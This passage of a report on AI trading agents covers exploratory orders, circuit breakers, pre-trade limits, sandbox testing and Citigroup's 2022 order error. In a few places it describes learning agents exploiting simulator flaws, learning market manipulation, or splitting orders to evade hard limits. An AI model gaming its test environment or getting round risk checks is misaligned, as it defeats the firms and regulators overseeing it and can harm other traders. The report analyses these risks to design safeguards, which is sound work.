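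### Exploration and correlated reaction

Most of these experiments measure how AI traders react to prices, news or each other. They say much less about the effects of exploration.

| Study | Do agents learn from their own results? | What the main comparisons vary |
|---|---|---|
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | Yes, one agent alone | Volatility |
| Goldstein | Yes, several at once | Noise, and whether agents plan |
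| Ross and colleagues | Not between rounds of the scenario test | Models, AI share and false commentary |
| Hansen and Lee | They remember earlier rounds | AI or human traders, and instructions |
| Karten and colleagues | Yes, from their recent sales and costs | Models, stabilising firms and visible prices |
| Kohli | No | AI share, providers and safeguards |

The first two studies come closest to this report's topic, because their agents discover strategies by exploring. But the harm they report comes mainly from what the agents do after learning. For example, a speculator that has learned to build a bubble will keep doing so after its exploration has faded.

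The correlation in Ross and colleagues' scenario test is less relevant to exploration. They averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, which removes much of the random variation that might lead a model to try different actions. So 0.48 is an estimate of how similarly models react. The correlation between their exploratory orders could be much lower, or it could be higher if the agents explored on the same schedule.

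Kohli's test of random noise is a rough imitation of independent exploration. Moderate noise had no clear effect on the tail loss, and only very heavy noise increased it. This fits the earlier calculation, in which independent trials mostly cancel out. However, the agents' random trades were never correlated, and the agents learned nothing from them.

A direct test would be to simulate the same market twice, with the same news and the same starting policies. The agents would explore in the first run and keep their policies frozen in the second, while fixed-rule programs such as stop-loss orders would react in both. The difference in price falls would measure the effect of exploration, and repeating the test with correlated trials would show how much correlation adds to that effect. Kohli's paired runs show how to keep everything else the same.

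### How far the results carry over

Goldstein argues that simulations with AI agents should predict real behaviour better than laboratory experiments with people do, because being in a laboratory does not in itself change how an algorithm behaves. This is a fair point about the agent, but the simulated market also has to be realistic, because a Q-learning program will learn something different if its rivals adapt faster, its data arrive late or trend-followers leave after losing money.

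The simulations also leave out much of what made the real crashes so fast. Kohli's agents act once a day, and Ross and colleagues' market maker keeps the same spread in every round, whereas real market makers withdrew in 2010. None of the experiments reproduces a millisecond order book that empties and refills. The experiments are more useful for comparing safeguards and finding mechanisms than for predicting how far a real market would fall.

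In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a test market to compare rule-based asset managers with ones that use language models. The project will examine how the AI managers interpret information and divide money between investments, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. In June 2026, BIS listed the project as ongoing and had not reported any results. The design should give better evidence on correlated reactions, but the published plan does not mention exploratory trades.

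## Circuit breakers: how they work and when they fail

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses or limits trading when prices cross a preset threshold. Most of these rules depend only on prices, so they work the same way whether a large investor, a software fault or a learner's exploratory order started the price move.

### Four designs

| Design | What it measures | Threshold | Action | How trading resumes |
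|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt | S&P 500 index against the previous close | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% | All shares stop for at least 15 minutes, or at 20% for the rest of the day | Usually an auction in each share |
| US price bands | One share against its average price over the past five minutes | Usually 5% for large companies, 10% for smaller ones | No trades outside the bands, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at a band for 15 seconds | An auction on the exchange that lists the share |
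| Short futures pause | Very fast moves in one futures price | Set for each contract | Trading stops for seconds | An auction |
| European volatility auction | The next trade's price against the last trade and the last auction | Set for each share, sometimes secret | Continuous trading gives way to an auction, usually for a few minutes | The auction's own price |

The market-wide halts date from 1988, the year after a crash in which share prices fell by a fifth in one day. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), the first thresholds were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, then about 12% and 19%. By 1996, share prices had risen so much that the same falls were only 4.5% and 7%. The SEC later switched to percentage thresholds, and in 2012 it lowered them to today's levels because the 9% fall of May 2010 had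 not reached the 10% threshold then in force.

If the index closed at 5,000 yesterday, today's thresholds are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. According to a rule filing by the exchange operator Cboe (2026), the first two thresholds can each halt trading only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. The NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) states that on two of its exchanges, the reopening auction must produce a price within set limits. If it can't, the exchange widens the limits and tries again five minutes later.

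One of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's short pauses, Stop Logic, halted E-mini trading for five seconds in May 2010. The exchange also has a daily price limit, which blocks trades beyond a certain price but lets trading continue within it. In October 2020 it set this limit at 7% for overnight trading in certain futures.

European Union law requires exchanges to be able to halt or constrain trading after a large, sudden price move, but lets them decide the details. Many exchanges compare the price of each potential trade with the last traded price to detect sudden jumps, and with the last auction price to detect gradual drift. Auctions often end at a random moment so that nobody can wait until the final instant to change an order.

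### One share through a pause

The US price bands are called limit up–limit down. Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $25.00 over the past five minutes. The bands sit 5% either side of that average, at $23.75 and $26.25, and no exchange may trade the shares outside them.

At 10:00:10, heavy selling brings the lowest offer down to $23.75. The best bid is $23.50, but nobody can trade there because it is below the band. The share is now in a limit state. If buyers take every share on offer at $23.75 within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel their offers, trading continues as normal. Neither happens, so at 10:00:25 the listing exchange declares a five-minute pause.

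During the pause, traders send orders for the reopening auction. Sellers want to sell 8,000 shares at any price. The bids are:

| Bid price | Shares | Total wanted at this price or higher |
|---|---|---|
| $24.00 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| $23.80 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| $23.60 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The highest price at which buyers want all 8,000 shares is $23.60, so every trade in the auction takes place at $23.60, even for buyers who bid more. The new bands are $22.42 and $24.78.

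Most limit states never become pauses. The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from the exchanges' LULD Operating Committee counts 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses that year, so about 89% of limit states ended within 15 seconds. About 65% of the pauses were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more.

The bands can miss a large fall if it is slow enough, because the average they are based on follows the price down. The committee's rules update that average only when it has moved by at least 1%. A share that fell by a steady 1% a minute would stay within about 4% of the average, and could lose 18% in 20 minutes without touching a band. The market-wide halt has the opposite weakness, because a 6.9% fall does not trigger it even if the fall takes only a minute.

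### Wider limits at night

Major US exchanges scheduled their first overnight session for 9 p.m. on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The protections are looser at night. Under the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the lower band is 20% below the lower of the closing price and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., and the upper band is 20% above the higher of the two. If a share closes at $25 and its last sale as of 7:45 p.m. is at $24, it can trade between $19.20 and $30.00 overnight.

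Shares that close at $1 or more also have a minimum band distance of $3. For a $10 share, this puts the bands at $7 and $13, or 30% away. The bands stay fixed all night, and reaching one does not start an automatic pause. The listing exchange can halt the share, which then stays halted until the session ends at 4 a.m.

The market-wide halts apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., and the price bands do not apply from 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. or from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. The trading firm Optiver, in *Market-wide circuit breakers*, asks for coordinated halts in shares and futures outside normal hours too.

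These details matter for exploring agents because night markets are thin. Overnight trading through brokers and banks was 0.8% of the total in the second quarter of 2026. The larger of the two orders in the earlier examples, at 1% of daily volume, would on average exceed a share's entire overnight volume.

### What a halt does to a cascade

A trading halt interrupts the feedback loop because programs that react to price changes have nothing to react to when there are no trades. But the cascade ends only if the loop gain is below 1 when trading resumes, meaning that each price change triggers trades that cause a smaller one.

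Suppose the gain is 0.6, as in an earlier example. If half the buyers leave, the same sales may move the price twice as far, which would raise the gain to 1.2. A pause gives slower buyers time to notice the low price, find money and get approval to trade. If they restore the lost liquidity, the gain returns to 0.6 and the selling dies out. But if they stay away, or lenders use the pause to demand more margin, the fall resumes when trading does.

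Circuit breakers first halted trading across US markets on 27 October 1997, when the Dow had lost 350 points, or 4.5%. Trading resumed after 30 minutes, and the index fell to the second threshold, 550 points down.

Pausing trading may work better than only blocking trades beyond a price limit. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market in which mistaken orders drive down the price of one share. Price limits and circuit breakers generally had similar effects when set to the same price range and time. But a price limit that moved too quickly left unfilled sell orders piled up at several prices, and these held back the recovery. The simulation covered mistaken orders in a single share, so it is weak evidence about a market-wide fall that follows bad news.

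### Rushing to sell before the halt

In 1994 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a theoretical model how a circuit breaker could cause the fall it was meant to prevent. Traders who expect a halt may sell earlier, even if they would rather have spread out their sales, and this pushes the price toward the threshold for a halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* how a circuit breaker can push prices down before it triggers. An investor cannot trade during a halt, whatever news arrives, so she wants to hold fewer shares when it begins. If many investors want to hold fewer shares, the price has to drop until someone else will take them. This pressure grows as the market nears the threshold.

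The researchers tested the model on E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached the threshold, and further sharp falls became more likely. Volatility rose most steeply close to the threshold. These results fit the model, but the effect of the rule is hard to isolate. The threshold is a fixed distance from the previous close, so a market near it has just fallen a long way, and such markets are volatile even without a circuit breaker.

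Studies of other circuit breaker designs found different results. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found no magnet effect before volatility interruptions, a type of trading pause common in Europe. Trading slowed as the price neared the threshold, and downward moves partly reversed. These results held whether or not traders knew the threshold. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) also found calmer trading near the daily price limits on individual shares.

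*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that hit their upper price limits during a market collapse. By one measure, the limits' pull on prices was six times as strong when the market index was within 3% of the level that triggers a market-wide halt.

The length of the halt probably explains part of the disagreement. An investor caught in a two-minute auction can sell two minutes later, so she gains little by rushing to sell before it. If a halt will close the whole market until tomorrow, she has a much stronger reason to sell now.

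### China's four days

China started using market-wide breakers on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index passed both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The authorities then dropped the rule.

After the first halt in China, an investor knew that another 2% fall would stop her from selling until the next day. In the US, the market has to fall another 6 percentage points to reach the second threshold, which halts trading for only another 15 minutes. Chen argues in Vereckey's article that China's 5% threshold was also too tight for such a volatile market, where falls of that size are more common.

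*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise prices and delayed their adjustment to news. This is the clearest case of a circuit breaker failing, but the evidence comes from two days in a market that was already falling, so it cannot show how far prices would have dropped without the rule.

### The US halts of March 2020

The index fell to the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. Each time, it fell further after trading resumed, but never reached the 13% threshold.

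| Date | Lowest point that day |
|---|---|
| 9 March | −8.01% |
| 12 March | −9.58% |
| 16 March | −12.18% |
| 18 March | −9.83% |

The halts operated as intended. Trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped on time, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. A working group of exchanges and trading firms found that volatility fell or levelled off afterwards and concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The exchanges' trade body, the WFE, also says the halts helped.

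The SEC approved the rule permanently but called the evidence on volatility inconclusive. Three of the four halts came at the start of the day, so there was hardly any earlier trading to compare with later trading. On 16 March the halt began one second after the opening. Volatility also tends to fall during a normal morning, even without a halt. The SEC did find that the halts caused no apparent harm.

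The working group saw no magnet effect, because the index settled at levels unrelated to 7% or 13%. This is weak evidence, since a magnet effect would show mainly in the minutes before the fall reached 7%. The index had fallen by at least 6% on only five days since the current price bands began, and on four of those the fall reached 7%. With so few days, all in the same fortnight, the pandemic could easily explain this instead of the rule. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped functioning as it neared the threshold, and thinks it would probably have managed without the halts.

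### Missing prices on 24 August 2015

Halting trading in one asset can disrupt trading in others, because traders use the price of one asset to value another. The clearest example is the morning of 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after Chinese shares fell heavily.

Market makers in an exchange-traded fund compare its price with the value of the shares it holds. If the fund trades at $95 and its holdings are worth $100, they can buy the fund and sell the holdings, which brings the two prices together. But if a fifth of those holdings haven't opened or are paused, the market makers don't know whether the fund is worth $100 or $93, and they can't sell the paused shares to protect themselves. They bid much less or stop bidding, and the fund's price drops until it reaches its own price band.

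SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds that day. About a fifth of exchange-traded products fell by 20% or more at some point, compared with about one in 20 company stocks. The S&P 500 never fell far enough to trigger a market-wide halt, but its futures had been paused just before the opening, which removed another price that traders would normally have used. The pauses probably made the funds' prices worse by breaking the link between those prices and the prices of the shares the funds held, although the pauses did not start the fall.

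Exchanges have since changed how they reopen shares, in part by widening the auction's price limits in steps. After March 2020, futures exchanges also agreed to resume trading in S&P 500 futures five minutes before a market-wide halt ends, which gives share traders at least one current price to guide their orders.

### Frequent batch auctions

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges should hold auctions throughout the day, for example every tenth of a second, instead of trading continuously. Each auction would match the orders from that interval at one price, as in the reopening auction above. Being a millisecond faster than a rival would then rarely matter.

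Budish and his co-authors were concerned about the race for speed. When the E-mini's price moves, a market maker's quotes in the matching fund are briefly out of date, and the fastest trader profits at the market maker's expense. They found that the typical such opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit from each one stayed about the same. Later, using London Stock Exchange data, Budish, Matteo Aquilina and Peter O'Neill estimated that ending these races would lower the cost of liquidity by about 17%.

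The benefit for cascades is less certain, because the proposal was not designed to stop them. Auctions would slow a chain of reactions. In continuous trading, ten rounds of reactions at one millisecond each take a hundredth of a second. With an auction every tenth of a second, they would take one second, which is still too short for a person to step in.

Batch auctions would also help when learners explore independently, because most trial orders arriving in the same tenth of a second would cancel out before they affected the price. They would not help if the learners were all buying or all selling. Batching leaves the loop gain unchanged unless it draws in more buyers, perhaps because market makers no longer fear being a millisecond too slow.

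### Cancelling trades afterwards

Exchanges can also cancel trades made at prices far from the market, under rules for "clearly erroneous" executions. In May 2010, officials chose a 60% cutoff as the markets closed. US exchanges later wrote rules that set percentage cutoffs in advance. The 30% cutoff in the Knight Capital case came from one of these rules, for events that affect many shares.

Cancelling trades protects people whose stop-loss orders sold at absurd prices, but it may also discourage the buyers who could end a crash. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at $20 during a crash and sells them at $38 as the price recovers, for a profit of $18,000. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, she has sold 1,000 shares she does not own. Buying them back at $40 costs her $2,000 more than she received. A trader who fears this may wait until the price is safely above the cutoff for cancellation.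 If the cutoff is known, traders can at least work out their risk. Nobody has measured how much buying the fear of cancellation prevented in the crashes described earlier.

Price bands block extreme trades, so fewer trades need to be cancelled. For this reason, exchanges have since 2022 narrowed the cases they will review during normal hours. Erroneous-trade rules still matter at night. Nasdaq applies its rules to the overnight session, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Rule Change to Extend Trading*.

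A halt can reach some markets late. In March 2020, exchanges cancelled about 5,000 options trades reported after the halts had begun. Under Cboe's new rules, a halt officially starts when the listing exchange declares it, even if the message reaches other markets late, so that exchanges can judge such trades the same way.

### When traders learn the rules

The evidence so far comes from markets where people and mostly fixed programs did the trading. The claims below are inferences from that evidence and from how learning agents work.

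A learning agent could train on more than 10,000 single-share pauses from 2025 alone, but only four market-wide halts under the current thresholds, three of them near the opening. It will probably become good at predicting single-share pauses but not market-wide halts. Training on simulated market-wide halts would help only if the simulated traders reacted as real ones do.

The gaps in the data can also mislead an agent. Say it holds 1,000 shares at $23.90, just above the $23.75 band. If its training record stops when the pause starts, the most it appears to risk by holding the shares is a $150 loss. If the share reopens at $23.60, the actual loss is $300, and the agent couldn't sell during the five-minute pause. Cancelled trades cause a similar problem. If an agent has already learned from an $18,000 profit and the exchange then cancels the purchase, the agent needs to correct what it learned.

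Fixing the record could strengthen the magnet effect. An agent that knows the full cost of being caught has more reason to sell at $24.00. If many agents learn this, their sales make the pause more likely, which reinforces what they learned. Some may then learn to sell at $24.25 to get ahead of the others. The process would stop when selling early cost more than being caught in a pause, but by then selling could begin well above the official band.

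Clapham found no magnet effect with either known or secret thresholds, so short, single-share pauses may need little fixing. Where a fix is needed, secret thresholds might help for a while, but a learner that sees enough interruptions can estimate a threshold that stays the same. Exchanges could redraw the threshold at random each day, so that no particular price is the obvious place to sell. Chen suggests looking for direct signs of disorderly trading as well as price falls, and those signs would be harder to predict from the price alone. An agent might still discover that it can trigger a pause itself and buy cheaply in the auction, much as the lone learner in Tsaknaki and colleagues' simulation discovered manipulation.

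A pause alone may not be enough for learning agents. In five minutes, a person can check a program's holdings and decide whether to let it continue. An agent that trades without such a person has no new trades to learn from during the halt, so it may return with the same policy that led it to sell before. In a market made up mostly of these agents, a longer halt would help only if it brought in other buyers or gave operators time to change the agents' settings.

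## Test environments and limits on live orders

Circuit breakers trigger only after prices have moved. A trading firm can act earlier by testing a program away from the market and putting automatic checks between the program and the exchange. EU and UK rules require both, while the main US rule focuses mainly on the checks.

### Testing before the first order

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the EU's standard for algorithmic trading, sets out the fullest requirements. The UK kept it after leaving the EU, and its markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), publishes the UK version. A firm must test a new program in an environment separate from the one it trades in. The tests should show that the program does nothing unintended, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. A person chosen by senior management then authorises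 its use.

A conformance test checks only that a program works with the exchange's matching system and reads the exchange's data correctly. It should detect an error such as mistaking cents for dollars, but a program that sells heavily into every price fall could still pass if its orders are in the right format.

Once a year, the firm also tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This mostly tests capacity and would not reveal that a learner had picked up a dangerous strategy.

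The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. In their simulations, some firms replayed historical periods of market stress, some invented stress scenarios and others did both. The better firms quickly added each new episode of stress to their test data. Some simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few situations, and firms that bought their algorithms from a vendor relied on the vendor's simulations.

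### What replayed data leave out

These test environments are sandboxes, where agents can act with limited effects on the outside. The simplest kind replays recorded prices and orders. It understates trading costs because the agent's own orders do not change the recording, as the earlier example of a 50,000-share purchase showed.

For the same reason, a recording cannot show a cascade that the agent sets off. A replay of 6 May 2010 shows how a program would react to that crash, but not how the program would have changed it. Even if the program sold a billion dollars of futures at the worst moment, the recorded price would still recover as it did that day.

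Suppose a trial sale lowers the price by 0.10% and the real market's loop gain is 0.6. The result of the test depends heavily on the environment:

| Test environment | Total fall in the test |
|---|---|
| Recorded data | None |
| Recorded data with a price-impact formula | 0.10% |
| Simulated traders with a loop gain of 0.3 | 0.14% |
| Simulated traders with a loop gain of 0.6 | 0.25% |

Simulated traders help only if they react about as strongly as real ones, and small errors in the gain matter more as it approaches 1. If a simulator has a gain of 0.90 but the true gain is 0.95, a sale that causes a 1% fall in the simulator causes a 2% fall in the real market. The gain can also change quickly. On the crypto exchange Hyperliquid, Garcia Seuma's estimate rose from 0.03 one day to about 0.2 the next, so a simulator tuned to the first day would have missed most of the amplification on the second.

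### Markets made of simulated traders

A multi-agent simulator fills an artificial exchange with programs such as market makers, trend-followers and funds with stop-loss orders. Each follows its own trading rule and receives data with a different delay. When the agent under test buys 100 shares, those shares disappear from the order book and the other programs respond, first to the purchase and then to each other. Developers can let the agent explore freely in the simulator because its mistakes lose no real money.

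Researchers usually check a simulation's realism by comparing its prices with statistical patterns found in real markets. In those markets, extreme price moves are more common than a normal distribution predicts, and volatile periods cluster together. The direction of the next order is fairly easy to predict, but the direction of the next price change is not. A stricter check is whether the price impact of simulated metaorders, which are large orders executed in smaller pieces, follows the square-root rule and grows with the square root of their size.

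A simulator can pass all these checks even if its underlying mechanism is wrong. Clusters of volatility might come from bursts of news, from market makers who withdraw after losses, or from learners whose strategies never settle, as in the games that Sanders and colleagues studied. Three simulators, each built on one of these explanations, could produce similar price charts but respond very differently to one extra sell order.

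It would be better for a firm to send small orders at random times in the real market, send the same orders in the simulator, and compare how other traders respond. That takes many orders, since by the earlier estimate it takes about 100 trials to measure the price impact of a single small order size even roughly. The results would also mostly describe calm days, and collecting this evidence during a crash could make the crash worse.

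Learners make the problem harder because they find strategies that exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated trend-followers keep following trends however much money they lose, a learner may learn to profit by creating bubbles for them to buy into, as Goldstein's speculators did. Developers can reduce this risk by varying the simulated traders' rules during training and then testing the agent against traders it didn't encounter in training. This makes the agent less dependent on one set of assumptions, but it doesn't show how real traders would respond.

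### The first live orders

Before a program goes live, the EU standard requires the firm to set limits on how many instruments the program trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it holds and the number of exchanges it uses. A cautious firm might start with one company's shares on one exchange, orders of no more than $1,000 and a position of no more than $10,000.

Firms in the FCA's review introduced their programs slowly, starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. A pilot trade is much like an exploratory order, although the firm mostly wants to learn whether its program works.

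Every live order then has to pass the firm's pre-trade limits, automatic checks that can block it before it reaches the market. The EU standard requires these:

| Check | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders outside a set price range |
| Maximum value and volume | Unusually large orders |
| Message limit | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders |
| Execution throttle | Further trading after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person turns the system back on |

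The throttle is probably the most useful of these for an exploring agent, because the agent's trials may look harmless one at a time. The firm also has to count orders toward its limits as soon as it sends them, so a missing trade confirmation can't keep the count at zero.

If these checks fail, the firm needs a kill switch. The standard requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. Cancelling orders does not undo trades, so the firm may still own shares it has to sell. If the program is a market maker, cancelling its quotes also removes liquidity that others may need. The standard therefore also requires firms to be able to shut a program down without creating disorderly conditions.

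In the US, the Market Access Rule (reprinted by Nasdaq as *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*) covers brokers that trade on an exchange or give their customers access to one. It requires automatic checks that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits. If a customer has used $4.8 million of a $5 million limit, the broker's system must reject an order for another $300,000. The system must also reject orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, and orders that seem to be duplicates. Knight Capital broke the rule in 2012 by having no automatic limit that could stop its router.

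The broker has to review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, says in its guidance *Market Access Rule* that this certificate is based on periodic tests of the controls.

The US rule does not require a broker to simulate how a strategy would behave in a falling market. This omission matters for learning agents, though a good automatic limit works regardless of what the agent has learned. FINRA's *Market Access* quotes the rule's stated aims, which include protecting other participants and the stability of the financial system. But credit and capital limits mainly reflect how much the broker and its customers can afford to lose.

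### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order to sell $444 billion. Two UK regulators investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order through Citigroup's systems. The *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and the largest trading firms, examines the weaknesses behind the error.

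The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600. A box on the screen normally showed the total value, but its price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price. The box showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields displayed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

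| What happened to the order | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits in the order-entry system blocked part | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected part on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic checks suspended part during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No check suspended the remainder | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold shares before the trader cancelled | 283 | $1.4 billion |

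The last row overlaps with the two above it, because Citigroup had already sold some shares in most of the suspended orders.

The hard limits, which a trader cannot override, stopped more than half of the order's value. They applied to each stock separately and blocked anything above $2 billion or 200 million shares. At least 226 of the 242 later suspensions came from a limit on the rate of messages. The selling algorithm also helped by spreading the order over the whole day.

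Warnings to the trader were much less effective. Citigroup's system put 711 of them in one window, which showed only 18 lines at a time, and let the trader dismiss all the soft warnings together. A second window showed the remaining total, $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". A soft limit of $100 million on the whole basket triggered correctly, but without market data it could display only a message that the value was unavailable.

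Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit on the total value of a basket, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk did not. London's hard limit of 95% of a stock's average daily volume applied to orders sent straight to an exchange, but not to orders sent through the selling algorithm. The FCA concluded that either limit would have stopped the entire basket if it had applied.

Another check suspended trading in a stock when its price had moved too far since the order arrived. It suspended only eight orders. Citigroup had widened the limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

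The people who should have noticed the mistake were slow too. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave. Its replacement did not act on 284 alerts about large orders while it rang other desks and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling. The trader found the error in a risk report and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after selling began. According to the PRA, a second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent its first email 20 minutes after the cancellation.

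The $1.4 billion of sales was 0.3% of the mistaken order but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Within five minutes of the start, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. The regulators say the fall coincided with the sales, so it is unclear how much other traders' reactions added to it. Citigroup lost $48 million and paid fines of £27.8 million to the FCA and £33.9 million to the PRA.

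The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following an order through all of them. A test of the whole path could have shown that the order-entry system would forward a basket worth far more than any client was likely to want.

After the error, Citigroup gave London the $4 billion basket limit and cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million. These limits should catch another mistake of that size. But $4 billion is almost three times what Citigroup sold that morning, so the limits are much too loose for exploration.

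### New guidance in 2025 and 2026

After the crash of May 2022, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators checked firms' pre-trade limits across the EU. Most firms had them, but the quality varied. ESMA responded with its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which advises that traders should be unable to get around a hard limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Citigroup's staff did roughly this in 2018, after an exchange rejected an order for exceeding its size limit. They split the order in two, but only the first half went through, without the offsetting sale, and the firm lost $2.7 million. A learning agent could learn to do the same if the limit applies only to individual orders. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the large original order, each piece and the running total.

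ESMA also suggests that firms consider retesting a program after they retrain it, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change. An agent that learns from every trade keeps changing after the firm tests it. If its average order grows by 1% a day, no single day's change looks important, but its orders double in size in 70 days.

One solution is to freeze the agent's policy between tests. Another is to let it keep learning but regularly compare its answers on a fixed set of test cases with those of the last approved version, rather than yesterday's version. The firm would switch the agent off when the difference passed a set limit. The second approach keeps more of the benefit of learning, but it can miss changes that the test cases don't cover.

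In the UK, an October 2025 revision changed the article on firms' annual self-assessments but not those on testing, preset limits and kill switches. The FCA has proposed moving standards for exchanges' own systems into its handbook, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*.

The FCA's newer scheme, AI Live Testing, lets firms try AI systems on real customers or in real markets with help from the regulator. It is meant for products that are nearly ready to launch (FCA, *AI Live Testing now open for applications*, 2026). The *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* allow the FCA to consider individual guidance and, where appropriate, waivers or changes to its rules. Joining does not automatically exempt a firm from any rules.

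Eight firms, including Barclays and UBS, joined the second group in April 2026. Jones (2026) reports in *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* that their projects include investment support for consumers, explanations of credit scores, and checks on identity and money laundering. None of these projects tests how trading agents affect one another, so they won't provide evidence about exploratory orders, although the scheme could be a good place to study such orders under supervision. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027, according to its *FS25/5* (2025).

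### Limits inside the learner

Designers can also build limits into the way an agent learns. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent has to maximise its reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit:

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

E means the expected value, and d is the limit. A common method trains the agent to maximise reward − λ × cost, where λ (lambda) is the weight on each unit of cost. The training program raises λ when the average cost is above d and lowers it when the average is below d.

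Say a large order earns $100 and has a cost of 8 units, while a small one earns $70 and has a cost of 3. If λ is 4, the large order scores 68 and the small one 58, so the agent prefers the large order. If λ is 7, the scores are 44 and 49, so it prefers the small one. If the average cost per order is limited to 5 units, the agent can send large orders at most 40% of the time.

The designer chooses what counts as a cost, so the cost can include effects on other traders, such as the price change in the minute after an order. That makes the method attractive for shared markets. But such effects are hard to measure, and the agent may exceed the limit many times before λ reaches the right level. Training the agent in a simulator and keeping separate hard limits on live orders is safer.

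A conservative bandit limits its risk while it is still learning. A bandit is a learner that repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. A conservative bandit also has a baseline action whose reward it knows, and with high probability its total reward must never fall below a set share of what the baseline would have earned. It tries something new only when it has earned enough to absorb a bad result.

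For example, suppose the baseline order earns $10, a trial loses at most $40, and the agent must keep at least 90% of the baseline's earnings. After 100 baseline orders, it has $1,000. If it then makes two trials and both lose $40, it has $920, just above the required $918. A third trial could leave it with $880 when it needs $927, so it has to place more baseline orders first. If every trial loses $40, the agent can make one for every 49 baseline orders. If trials turn out better, it can make the next one sooner.

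This works only if the $40 worst case is right and the baseline stays safe. In a shared market, other traders may learn to anticipate the baseline order and make it less profitable. The rule also protects only the agent's own earnings, so a manipulative strategy that reliably makes money would easily pass.

### A budget for exploration

The simplest limit is a cap on the number and size of trials. Suppose an agent may send at most 20 exploratory orders a day, and the expected cost of each is $50, whatever happened in the earlier ones. Expected costs add up even if the results are correlated, so

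expected daily cost ≤ 20 × $50 = $1,000

The actual cost of a trial can be higher than its expected cost. If a trial costs nothing 99% of the time and $5,000 the other 1%, its expected cost is $50. But an agent that runs 20 such trials in a day, each independent of the others, has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of losing at least $5,000. Capping the size and price of each order gives a firmer limit. An agent that buys 100 shares at no more than $10.03 each can lose at most $1,003 plus fees, even if the shares become worthless. Losses on short sales have no such maximum, because a price can rise without limit.

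None of this limits the cost to other people. The $50 covers what the agent pays, such as the spread, fees and the price impact on its own shares. Imagine that one trial in a million sets off a crash that costs others $1 billion. Twenty trials a day then have an expected cost to others of

20 × 0.000001 × $1,000,000,000 = $20,000

That is 20 times the agent's own budget. The figures for the probability and the damage are invented, and nobody has good estimates of either. But the agent could send trials for years without this cost appearing in its own results. It might even profit from a crash it started, if it sold at the old price and bought back at a lower one.

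The agent's own cost is also a poor measure of how fragile the market is. A trial sale leads to a total price fall seven times as large when the loop gain is 0.9 as when it is 0.3, but it costs the agent about the same in both cases because it goes through before most of the reactions.

A budget for each agent also does not limit the combined effect of correlated trials. If 100 agents each make 20 purchases, and each purchase is 0.01% of daily volume, together they buy 20% of that volume.

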